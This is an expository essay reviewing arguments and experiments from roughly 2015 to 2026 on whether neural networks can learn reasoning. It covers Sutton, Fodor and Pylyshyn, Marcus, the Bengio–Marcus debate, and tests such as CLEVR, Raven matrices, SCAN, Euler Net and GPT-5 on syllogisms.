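### Learned features and cheaper computing

Another argument that these successes would extend to reasoning rests on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton observes that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to ignore this because the computing available during a single project is roughly fixed, and the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Sutton argues that this helps at first, but the built-in knowledge complicates the program and makes it harder to take advantage of more computing, so progress levels off. Search and learning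 can use as much computing as is available, and they eventually perform better.

Sutton draws on chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical recognisers beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep networks, which rely even less on human knowledge, later beat the statistical recognisers. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones such as SIFT. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. By this reasoning, learned methods would also replace hand-written rules of logic.

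The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days, arguing that convolution is itself a human idea about images, built in by hand. Sutton acknowledges in the essay that modern vision networks keep "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Chess is also a mixed case, because Deep Blue combined enormous search with a hand-written formula for judging positions.

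Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, replied that built-in knowledge and data can substitute for each other, so the lesson holds where data are plentiful and fails where they are scarce. Later results in vision fit this view well, since vision transformers overtook residual networks only when trained on far more images. Researchers disagreed about whether reasoning resembles a field with plentiful data.

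Sutton's argument also falls slightly short of what neural network enthusiasts needed, because it treats search as equal in importance to learning. It therefore counts against hand-coded knowledge of a subject but not against step-by-step calculation.

### Go as a test of intuition

Go was especially important in these arguments because strong players often cannot explain their moves. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions from examples, about a decade earlier than experts expected. Some people argued that if a program could learn intuition, it might also learn other abilities that people cannot put into words.

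In January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, went further and took AlphaGo's success as a sign that neural networks had captured something fundamental about intelligence, since people play Go with the same general-purpose brain they use for everything else. A commenter in a forum discussion, *[Link] AlphaGo*, objected that this "proves too much". People also play chess with that brain, so when programs beat them, one could have concluded by the same argument that searching through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that only better rules of thumb were missing.

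The objection is a good one, but AlphaGo was better evidence than Deep Blue that a general method existed. AlphaGo's networks used a design that had already worked on photographs, whereas Deep Blue's formula was useless outside chess.

The networks' success at intuitive judgments was weaker evidence about reasoning than about intuition, because the two are close to opposites. Andrew Ng, a leading advocate of deep learning, suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate almost any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Choosing a plausible Go move fits this description, but working through a proof does not. Gary Marcus thought even this rule was too generous, since people understand a sentence in under a second and machines of the time could not do that reliably.

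### What three advocates thought was missing

In the best-known statement of the case for deep learning, a review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explained why they expected learning to take over from logic. They did not claim that image classifiers could reason. In a logical system, they wrote, a symbol has no internal structure that matters. It is either the same as another symbol or different, and a rule has to bind it to a variable before it can be used. A neural network instead learns to represent a word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings get similar lists.

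Learned features help a network handle new combinations. A language model that counts three-word sequences from a 30,500-word vocabulary has about 28 trillion possible sequences to count, and what it learns about "Tuesday" does not carry over to "Wednesday". A network gives the two words nearly the same numbers, so it can treat a new sentence about Wednesday much like a familiar one about Tuesday. In principle, twenty learned yes-or-no features can describe more than a million combinations, most of which need not appear in training.

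Recurrent networks quickly became competitive at machine translation by turning an English sentence into a list of numbers and then turning the list into French, with no explicit grammar or logic. LeCun and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that understanding a sentence needs symbols and rules of inference, and suggested that everyday reasoning consists of many simultaneous analogies.

However, good translation is only indirect evidence of understanding. Marcus cited an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang had sixteen models answer questions about passages of text. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each passage, the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

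For harder reasoning, LeCun and colleagues looked to networks with an added memory. One such network had learned to sort a list, and another could say where Frodo was after reading a fifteen-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*. They concluded that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, but that this would take "new paradigms" to replace rules applied to symbols with operations on large vectors.

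### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

The oldest of the objections predates all of these systems. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 against connectionism, the movement that explained the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued as follows:

1. Thoughts come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
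2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, as the two sentences do.
3. The states of a connectionist network have no such parts. One unit or pattern stands for one thought and another for the other, and nothing about the first guarantees the second.
4. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network, at least at the level where thoughts are.

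Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the neural network view of the mind to learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say the first can also say the second. They thought animals' abilities were linked in the same way, and were prepared to bet that no animal could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle without also being able to learn the reverse.

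Their opponents mostly attacked the claim that networks lack parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to represent structure inside networks. Paul Smolensky's tensor product, from the same year, is one of the clearest. Each role in a sentence gets a list of numbers, and so does each thing that can fill the role. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's role is (0, 1). Multiplying each filler by its role and adding the results gives a grid for each thought:

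```
John loves the girl        the girl loves John

      1  3                        3  1
      2  1                        1  2
```

The first column holds the lover and the second the loved one. Multiplying the left-hand grid by the role (1, 0) returns (1, 2), which is John. A network that can build and read the left-hand grid can build and read the other, because the same operations produce both. In simulations reported in *Systematicity*, two common types of network generalised less than human subjects did, and tensor networks overcame this limitation.

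Defenders of the original argument answered with a dilemma, set out in *Systematicity redux*. A network that cannot explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by building a system of symbols out of units offers no alternative to symbols. Smolensky argued that there was another possibility. According to Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), he held that people apply explicit rules consciously but rely on a separate intuitive process, whose units do not correspond to the concepts people have words for.

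The dilemma matters much less to engineers than to psychologists, because an engineer who wants a machine that reasons would be happy with a network that had learned to build a system of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could serve as the hardware for such a system, but their argument leaves open whether gradient descent would ever find one without a designer arranging the roles and fillers in advance. In practice, their challenge is to achieve systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly.

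### Few examples, bought skill and causes

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, compared how people and networks learn. In the Atari game Frostbite, DQN scored less than a tenth as much as a human games tester who had practised far less. A person who has learned the game can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible, while DQN would need retraining. Lake and colleagues argued that people can do this because they build models of cause and effect and start with some grasp of objects, physics and other minds.

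One objection to comparing people with DQN is that people bring years of experience, while DQN starts with random weights. Lake and colleagues accepted that people have this head start and argued that machines should therefore get a similar one. In a published reply, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed that machines need models of the world, but wanted machines to learn these for themselves with as little hand-engineering as possible. The remaining disagreement was over how much knowledge people should build in.

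François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, questioned whether high scores measure intelligence at all. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In the extreme case, a program could play perfect Go without any understanding by looking up the best move for every position in a table. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice.

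AlphaGo Zero looks much less impressive when judged by how much practice it needed. It played 4.9 million games in three days, about 45 times the 110,000 or so that a professional would play at ten games a day for thirty years. Defenders can answer that practice games are easy for a computer to play, and that evolution gave people the equivalent of a great deal of practice. This is a good reason not to dismiss skill gained through so much practice, but it applies only where a program can generate its own practice, as it can in Go.

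Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causality, saw a different limit. A network that learns to predict one thing from another learns associations, and no quantity of associations settles what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
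| 100 severe cases | 40 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| All 200 patients | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

A system that predicts recovery from whether a patient took the drug would learn that patients who took it do worse. Yet the drug helps in both groups. To find its effect, one has to weight the groups by their size in the whole population:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

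where "do" means giving the drug to everyone. The answer is ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%, against ½ × 80% + ½ × 30% = 55% if nobody takes it. This calculation depends on knowing that severity influenced the doctors' decisions. If severity were instead something the drug had altered, the table could look exactly the same and the adjustment would be wrong. Pearl concluded, in a passage that van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, quote, that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines".

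Pearl's objection applies more strongly to ImageNet networks than to Go programs. A program that chooses its own moves and observes the results is intervening, and so is DQN. But AlphaZero's search had the rules of the game, which are a complete and correct causal model of the board. Pearl's argument also does not require the model to be hand-written, and in 2019 Bengio and colleagues were already working on networks that learn causal structure from the effects of interventions.

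### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus gathered most of these complaints into one list. The examples are Marcus's own:

| Limit of deep learning | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs a great deal of data | People can use the word "schmister", a sister aged between 10 and 21, after a single definition |
| Transfers poorly | Small changes to Breakout defeat a trained player |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure | Sentences with clauses inside clauses |
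| Struggles with open-ended inference | Telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" |
| Is hard to inspect | Millions of weights without readable labels |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Learning how towers of blocks fall without Newton's laws |
| Cannot inherently tell cause from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary rise together |
| Presumes a stable world | Google's flu predictions missed the peak of 2013 |
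| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Yellow and black stripes labelled as a school bus |
| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees that would let people build larger systems on top |

The entries about inspection and engineering are complaints about using networks, and a system could have both problems and still reason well. Marcus attributed many of the other entries to a single weakness, that networks generalize between their training examples but not beyond them.

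In 1997, Marcus trained small fully connected networks to copy numbers written in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The training set contained only even numbers. The networks copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example.

This happens because the loss gradient for a weight is a multiple of the input that the weight acts on. The training numbers were all even, so their last binary digit was always 0. The weights on that input therefore never changed, and the last output unit learned to output 0, so 15, which is 1111 in binary, becomes 1110, which is 14.

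Copying the number and copying it with the last digit replaced by zero fit the even numbers equally well. The networks' answers were therefore not irrational, since the data do not determine which rule the teacher intended. People choose the first rule because they already prefer such rules. The right assumption can also be built into a network. If the network applied one small filter to every digit, as a convolutional network would, it would learn to copy a 1 from the other positions and do the same at the last one. Marcus granted that convolution solves problems of this kind when they involve shifts in position, but he saw no general solution.

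Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, complained that Marcus had overlooked achievements such as machine translation. But Marcus had qualified most of the limits of deep learning he listed with "thus far", and he argued for keeping it as one tool among many and supplementing it with others.

### AlphaGo as a hybrid system

Marcus wanted to supplement deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. By 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of formal logic. Such programs were good at proofs but bad at vision, the reverse of deep networks, and a hybrid system would combine the strengths of both.

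Symbolic programs also had serious faults. Van Harmelen and ten Teije list the effort of writing down expert knowledge, poor handling of noise and exceptions, and explosive growth in the number of possible inferences. Hector Levesque, a specialist in logic and AI, had doubted since 1988 that everyday thought could rest on logic. People know at once, for example, that a crocodile could not run a steeplechase, without having seen one try or worked through a proof.

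Marcus argued that the most admired success of deep learning, AlphaGo, was already a hybrid because it chose its moves by tree search. Van Harmelen and ten Teije agreed, and diagrammed it as a learning component whose outputs feed a classical search. They remarked that this contradicted the popular belief that AlphaGo was a single learning system. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus argued similarly about AlphaGo's successors, whose designers had built in the search procedure, the rules of the game and convolution.

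Others emphasized how little of the same programs people had written by hand. Yudkowsky described AlphaGo Zero as "built entirely out of neural nets with no handcrafted features". The claim about features is nearly right, but AlphaGo Zero also used search, without which it was weaker than the best professionals.

Both sides had a point about AlphaGo. Its hand-written search contained almost no knowledge of how to play Go well, and the same search was used for chess and shogi, which fits Sutton's argument. But the search also applied exact rules to explicit positions, however unusual, and in that respect it resembled symbolic reasoning, unlike the network. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that general methods beat expert knowledge, but it is poor evidence that a network could do without a separate procedure for thinking ahead.

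### The Bengio–Marcus debate

Yoshua Bengio and Marcus debated these questions in Montreal on 23 December 2019. They agreed on a surprising amount, including that the networks of the day performed badly in situations unlike their training data, and that machines needed to handle causes and recombine what they had learned. Lizée (2022), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Brain*, summarises Bengio's position using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. Bengio thought deep learning was adequate for System 1 tasks and could evolve to handle System 2.

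Marcus and Bengio disagreed over how to extend deep learning to reasoning. Marcus wanted machines to have operations over variables from the start, and thought the quickest way was to combine networks with the tools of symbolic AI. Bengio wanted the benefits of symbols without those tools, through networks that would learn a small number of high-level variables and use attention, a learned way of selecting what to focus on, to work with a few of them at a time.

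Part of the argument was about what "deep learning" meant. Bengio objected that Marcus's criticisms applied to particular older networks, while deep learning was a broad approach that kept acquiring new components. Marcus suspected that such a flexible term could be stretched to cover any success. His suspicion was reasonable, but "hybrid" has the same problem, since it could describe any network attached to a search procedure or a calculator. The claims can be tested only by asking, for a particular system, whether a person wrote the part that handles the symbols or training produced it.

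Bengio, LeCun and Hinton held to their position in *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), again contrasting hand-designed rules of inference with representations learned from data. In a video accompanying the paper, Bengio said of the view that some problems need classical symbolic AI, "But our work suggests otherwise" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021).

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero also revived a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI project might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected general AI to come from many firms, each contributing specialised parts and accumulated knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep improvements in design to matter far more.

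Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson on several points. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory built it from a simple design, without relying on a market of parts suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to playing far better than all of them, without any program improving its own design. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and admitted losing money betting against its progress.

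Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool among the many that computing already had. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people do, but neither ability brought general AI much closer. He argued that useful software mostly consists of complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. An AI able to do most of an economy's work would have a range of skills more like a nation's than a product's, and no nation's economy depends on one invention. Hanson asked for statistics showing that AI advances come in larger and more general jumps than other software advances do. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists examples of big, sudden innovations of this kind among the evidence that could change his mind.

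Hanson's reply is stronger on generality, because AlphaGo Zero was a general method that produced a narrow system, and the debate was about broad systems. Yudkowsky's position is stronger on human knowledge, because Hanson had expected accumulated expertise to slow any newcomer down, and in Go it did not.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world where a program can practise against itself, and answered that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. Yudkowsky wanted the claim that the real world is different because its facts are slow to gather stated as an explicit assumption, so that people could watch for evidence against it. The assumption is plausible for medicine or management, where each trial takes months, but much less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds.

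## Experiments that tested convolutional networks on reasoning tasks

Between 2016 and 2019, several groups built small tests of how well the networks of the time could reason. The tests use simple pictures and sentences, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in a relation or a rule. A low score may be due to the network's design, to training examples that never singled out the rule, or to the test itself. Badly built tests can also raise scores by leaving clues that let a network find the answer without reasoning.

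### Same or different

In the simplest test, the network has to say whether two shapes in a picture are identical. Matthew Ricci, one of the researchers who ran it, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it was a good test because the answer doesn't depend on what the shapes look like. Two blue triangles and two red circles both count as "same", so recognising triangles or circles doesn't help.

In *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), Kim, Ricci and Serre tested convolutional networks on 23 problems drawn as closed black curves on white. One problem is to tell whether two curves are identical. Another is to tell whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. They trained nine small networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on a million pictures per problem. The networks learned many of the problems about position but did worse on those about sameness. In the hardest problem, one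 shape is the mirror image of the other across a line midway between them. People in an earlier study had worked out this rule from about six examples on average, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

Because the 23 problems also differ in appearance, the researchers tested two questions on the same set of new pictures. Each picture contained two small square patterns of black and white cells, with one label for whether the patterns matched and another for whether they lay side by side or one above the other. Networks learned the position question almost immediately in every run. On the matching question, when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the runs never got above chance in 20 million pictures. Enlarging the patterns from 3 × 3 cells to 7 × 7 did not cause such failures, although it raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to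 more than 500 trillion.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks were learning "subtraction templates", filters with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Here is a small one for 2 × 2 patterns:

```
   template         identical pair      different pair

+1 +1   -1 -1       +1 -1   +1 -1       +1 -1   -1 -1
+1 +1   -1 -1       -1 +1   -1 +1       -1 +1   -1 +1

                       total 0             total 2
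```

Identical patterns always cancel to zero, but so do some different ones, so the network needs several templates with different weights. A template works whatever the patterns look like, which would explain why larger patterns did no harm. However, it works only when the two patterns are separated by one exact distance and direction. Convolution can slide a template across the picture but cannot adjust it to fit a different separation. Widening the picture from 60 pixels to 180 gives two 4 × 4 patterns about ten times as many relative positions, and each position needs its own templates.

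The difficulty disappeared when the researchers separated the patterns by hand and gave each one its own copy of the convolutional layers. This network learned to match patterns within 5 million pictures at every size. Kim and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks lack a way to treat objects as separate things. They proposed that brains do this through feedback processes such as attention and working memory.

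Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, showed that networks can solve the 23 problems of the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test without feedback connections. Their feedforward ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, reached high accuracy on all of them with 28,000 training images. With only 1,000 images, it still did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* points out that people show no clear gap between the two kinds of problem, which suggests that the difficulty is particular to convolutional networks. But people's lifelong practice at comparing things may explain why they show no gap, and there is no one without such practice to test.

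These test pictures were new but of the same kind as the training pictures. In 2022 Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers tested pretrained ResNets on other kinds of shapes, and the networks did much worse. On one set of pictures made of lines, they did no better than chance, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025).

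### Questions about scenes

The CLEVR benchmark (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) pairs computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions. A typical question is whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. A program generates each question from a chain of steps, such as finding the red object, finding everything to its left and counting the result.

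Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR because earlier picture-question benchmarks let systems score well without reasoning. If most questions about bananas have the answer "yellow", a system can answer them without using the picture. According to *Toward human-level concept learning*, CLEVR's designers discarded generated questions until the answers were evenly spread. Even so, a program that guesses likely answers from the question type alone gets 41.8% right, so a score of 50% is only 8.2 points better than that.

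Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, reported these scores:

| | All questions | Comparing two objects' attributes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6% | 96.0% |
| Guessing from the type of question | 41.8% | 51.3% |
| LSTM that reads the question, no picture | 46.8% | 51.8% |
| Convolutional network and LSTM | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| The same with attention | 68.5% | 52.3% |
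| The same with attention, retuned by Santoro's team | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| Convolutional network, LSTM and relation module | 95.5% | 97.1% |

The relation module computes

answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

where q is the LSTM's summary of the question, and oᵢ and oⱼ are the convolutional network's outputs at two positions in the picture. Four convolutional layers reduce each image to an 8 × 8 grid, so there are 64 positions and 4,096 pairs. One small network, g, processes every pair, and another, f, turns the sum into an answer. Convolution applies one set of weights at every position, and the relation module extends the idea by applying one set to every pair of positions. The network therefore learns to compare only once.

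Santoro and colleagues isolated the module's effect with Sort-of-CLEVR, a simpler dataset of flat coloured shapes. A network with the relation module scored above 94% both on questions about one object and on questions about relations, such as the shape of the object farthest from the grey one. A network with ordinary fully connected layers also scored above 94% on questions about one object, but stopped improving at 63% on questions about relations. Both networks had the same convolutional layers, so the difference came from how they combined those layers' outputs.

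The network's 95.5% on CLEVR beat the human score, but people lost most of their marks on counting and comparing numbers, probably through inattention, since counting blocks isn't conceptually hard. The network had trained on about 700,000 questions, and it is less clear what it learned from them. Kim and colleagues trained a relation network to say whether two Sort-of-CLEVR objects were the same, leaving out one combination of colour and shape. For example, it saw cyan circles and green squares but never a cyan square. It reached about 90% on the training pictures but stayed at chance on pictures with the missing combination.

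This is a clear failure of systematic generalisation. The training set made it likely, however, because with only eleven kinds of object the network could memorise each kind instead of learning colour and shape separately. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR that tests systematic generalisation by pairing colours and shapes differently in training and test.

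### Picture matrices

Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, shows a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the test-taker picks it from a few candidates, usually eight. In one kind of puzzle, the third picture in each row has a shape wherever exactly one of the first two does. If the first picture has shapes at the top left and centre, and the second at the centre and bottom right, the third has them at the top left and bottom right.

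Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, generated 1.2 million training puzzles of this kind by program. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation (such as "increases along the row"), a type of object (shape or line) and an attribute (such as size or colour). Many puzzles also contain distracting variation that follows no rule. These are the scores on new puzzles:

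| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network | 62.6% |
| ResNet-50 that scores each answer separately | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.0% |
| LSTM fed by a small convolutional network | 35.8% |
| Plain convolutional network | 33.0% |
| ResNet-50 that sees only the eight answers | 22.4% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

The Wild Relation Network applies Santoro's module to the eight given pictures together with each candidate answer in turn. The researchers reported no human score, because people come to such tests without training while the networks had seen over a million examples. In informal trials, people with experience of the test got more than 80% right, while people new to it often got every question wrong.

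The network that saw only the answer choices scored ten points above guessing, so the choices alone carry some information about which one is correct. The plain convolutional network solved about a third of the puzzles, and much of that score may have come from the same information.

Barrett and colleagues then withheld particular elements from the training puzzles. The table compares the Wild Relation Network's scores on validation puzzles similar to its training puzzles with those on puzzles that contain a withheld element.

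| Withheld from training | Familiar puzzles | Puzzles with the withheld element |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Every other value of colour and size | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Certain pairs of rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Certain rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| The upper half of colour and size values | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The network did fairly well on values between familiar ones and, to some extent, on new combinations of familiar rules. It performed exactly at chance on rules about the colour of shapes, although it had learned the same relations for the colour of lines. Barrett and colleagues write that a person who could do one could almost certainly do the other.

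Training the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as choose an answer, raised its ordinary score from 62.6% to 76.9% and its score on new pairs of rules to 56.3%. On the upper half of values it scored 15.5%, slightly worse than before. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020) later reported an ordinary score of 98.0% with a deeper relation network. That score covers only familiar rules, so it doesn't show whether the deeper network would also succeed on withheld ones.

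### Commands made of known words

A person who learns the verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a test of this ability. The network reads a command and writes out the actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times.

SCAN's main strength is its control over what the network has seen. In the random split, the test commands are new but resemble the training commands. In the "jump" split, the network sees "jump" only by itself, then has to follow commands such as "run twice and jump". In the "around right" split, it sees "around" and "right" but never together. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, compared a convolutional model with earlier results for two kinds of recurrent network:

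| | Random | Jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 100% | 12.5% | – |
| Convolutional model | 100% | 69.2% | 56.7% |

On the random split alone, all three would have seemed to have mastered the language. The convolutional model did far better than the others on the harder splits, but the comparison favored it in two ways. It had about four times as many weights as the best LSTM, and each figure is for the best of roughly 2,500 settings, chosen by their scores on the test. The setting that did best across all three splits got 60.7% on "jump" and 53.3% on "around right". The model also used attention to link the command to the actions, and its scores on the harder splits mostly fell when the researchers removed some of that attention, so convolution doesn't explain all of its advantage.

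The model's errors did not fit the pattern Dessì and Baroni expected, in which it would have learned some rules, such as "twice", and missed others, such as "thrice". It correctly carried out "jump left after walk" but left out the jump in "jump left after run". It carried out "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". A program that applied one rule for "around right" would get both right or both wrong. Yet a model that gets more than half of such commands right must have learned more than a list of examples. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) takes the result as a sign that networks can be productive, meaning able to handle new inputs, without working by composition. A later comparison on related language tasks, reported in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024), also found that a convolutional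 model did better than an LSTM, and that a transformer did better than both.

The convolutional model scored close to 0% when test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training. It was designed to learn a separate marker for each position in a sequence, so it had no trained marker for positions beyond the longest training example.

### A game agent with symbols

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, built the kind of hybrid system that Marcus later recommended. They tested it on a game in which the player, a plus sign, moves around a screen, gaining a point for touching a cross and losing one for touching a circle. The objects always form the same grid in one version and are placed at random in another.

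A small convolutional network, trained without labels on 5,000 images, finds the objects in each frame. Hand-written code lists their types and positions and follows each object from frame to frame. For each pair of object types, the program learns a table of how good each move is, given how far apart the two objects are. What it learns about a cross one step above the player therefore applies anywhere on the screen.

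The table shows the share of touched objects that were crosses, where 50% means the player took no notice of the type:

| Trained on | Tested on | Hybrid agent | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Grid | about 70% | 100% |
| Random positions | Random positions | about 70% | about 50% |
| Grid | Random positions | about 70% | about 50% |

DQN, the Atari program, got a perfect score on the fixed grid by learning to move diagonally down, a route that hit only crosses but does not work on other layouts. The hybrid agent never scored above 70%, partly because it could only consider nearby objects, but its score dropped little when the layout changed.

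The experiment is only modest evidence for using symbols. Training lasted at most 100,000 time steps, a tiny fraction of what DQN had needed for Atari. Garnelo and colleagues accept that DQN might eventually learn the random game, though they doubt it could do so from the grid alone. The hybrid agent also started with useful assumptions, such as that objects persist and that nearby ones matter most. Varied training can replace some of these assumptions, but it may take a lot of variety. In 2018 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that convolutional agents in a platform game needed thousands of different levels before they played well on new ones.

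### Syllogisms from circle diagrams

Syllogisms can also be drawn as circles. If "all A are B", circle A lies inside circle B, and if "no A are B", the circles don't overlap. Euler Net, which Mateja Jamnik and Pietro Liò introduced with a colleague in 2018, is a convolutional network that takes two such drawings as input and predicts how the two circles that weren't drawn together must relate. If blue lies inside green and green inside red, the correct output is that red contains blue. After training on 80,000 examples, it scored 99.8% on 8,000 test examples.

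Jamnik and Liò have since argued that systems of this kind can never fully master logic. In *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) gave Euler Net circles of random size and position, and its accuracy fell to 56.0%. They then had a program generate random drawings with correct answers and retrain the network on its mistakes, mixed with nine times as many old examples. Accuracy peaked at 97.8% after 19 rounds. They also tested the retrained network on syllogisms of all 24 valid types, written as sentences that software converted into circles. The network scored 76% overall, with 100% on eight types and between 50% and 83.3% on the others.

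The drop from 99.8% to 56.0% is strong evidence that the original test measured familiarity with a particular style of drawing. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it is still unclear whether the last few points can be recovered in principle.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from 2025, on the same question. For each of the 256 possible forms of syllogism, the model had to decide whether the premises and the conclusion could all be true together. The answers also determine which syllogisms are valid, because a conclusion follows from the premises exactly when its negation cannot be true alongside them.

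| Terms in the syllogism | Correct decision | Correct decision and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| Joined words, such as "City_Socrates" | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| Single letters | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| Long random strings | 100% | 90.2% |

The row of random strings is a harsher version of the test with "glims" and "torbs", and GPT-5 decided all 256 cases correctly. By the stricter measure, the best scores in an earlier study were 46.9% for GPT-3.5 and 82.4% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 gave a faulty explanation for 25 of its 256 correct decisions, which matters to anyone who relies on its reasons as well as its answers.

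Dong and colleagues argue that no amount of data would close the remaining gap. One premise is that training data cannot keep the valid types of syllogism apart. "Some X are Y" can be drawn as overlapping circles, X inside Y, or Y inside X, so any single drawing contains more information than the sentence. If someone draws X inside Y and Y inside Z, the picture shows that all X are Z, but "some X are Y" and "all Y are Z" imply only that some X are Z. This flaw in Euler Net's input probably explains part of the 76%. But a system could avoid it by drawing all three cases and keeping only what holds in each, or by reading the sentence instead.

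For language models, the premise rests on how they choose words, but the probability of a word is not a judgement of whether a statement is valid. Although "all A are C" and "some A are C" are both correct after "all A are B, all B are C, therefore", the model can't give 100% to both, because its probabilities for the next word must add up to 100%. But if asked about the two conclusions separately, a model can answer "yes" to each with near certainty, and the experiment with GPT-5 tested one form at a time.

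The other premise is that recognising objects and drawing conclusions make conflicting demands on training, because a good recogniser fills in missing parts while logic must add nothing to the premises. Given two drawings that each contained only a green circle, Euler Net sometimes reported that blue contained red. After the researchers trained it to reject such drawings, it sometimes completed half-circles into whole ones. They conclude that every repair creates new inputs that the network will mishandle.

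Completing a partly hidden circle and rejecting a drawing that lacks a circle are conflicting demands in Euler Net, but a network could learn to do both because the inputs differ. A few rounds of repair on one small network cannot show that the repairs would never end. Half-circles also do not represent syllogisms. Ordinary logic software avoids the problem only because people give it symbols instead of pictures.

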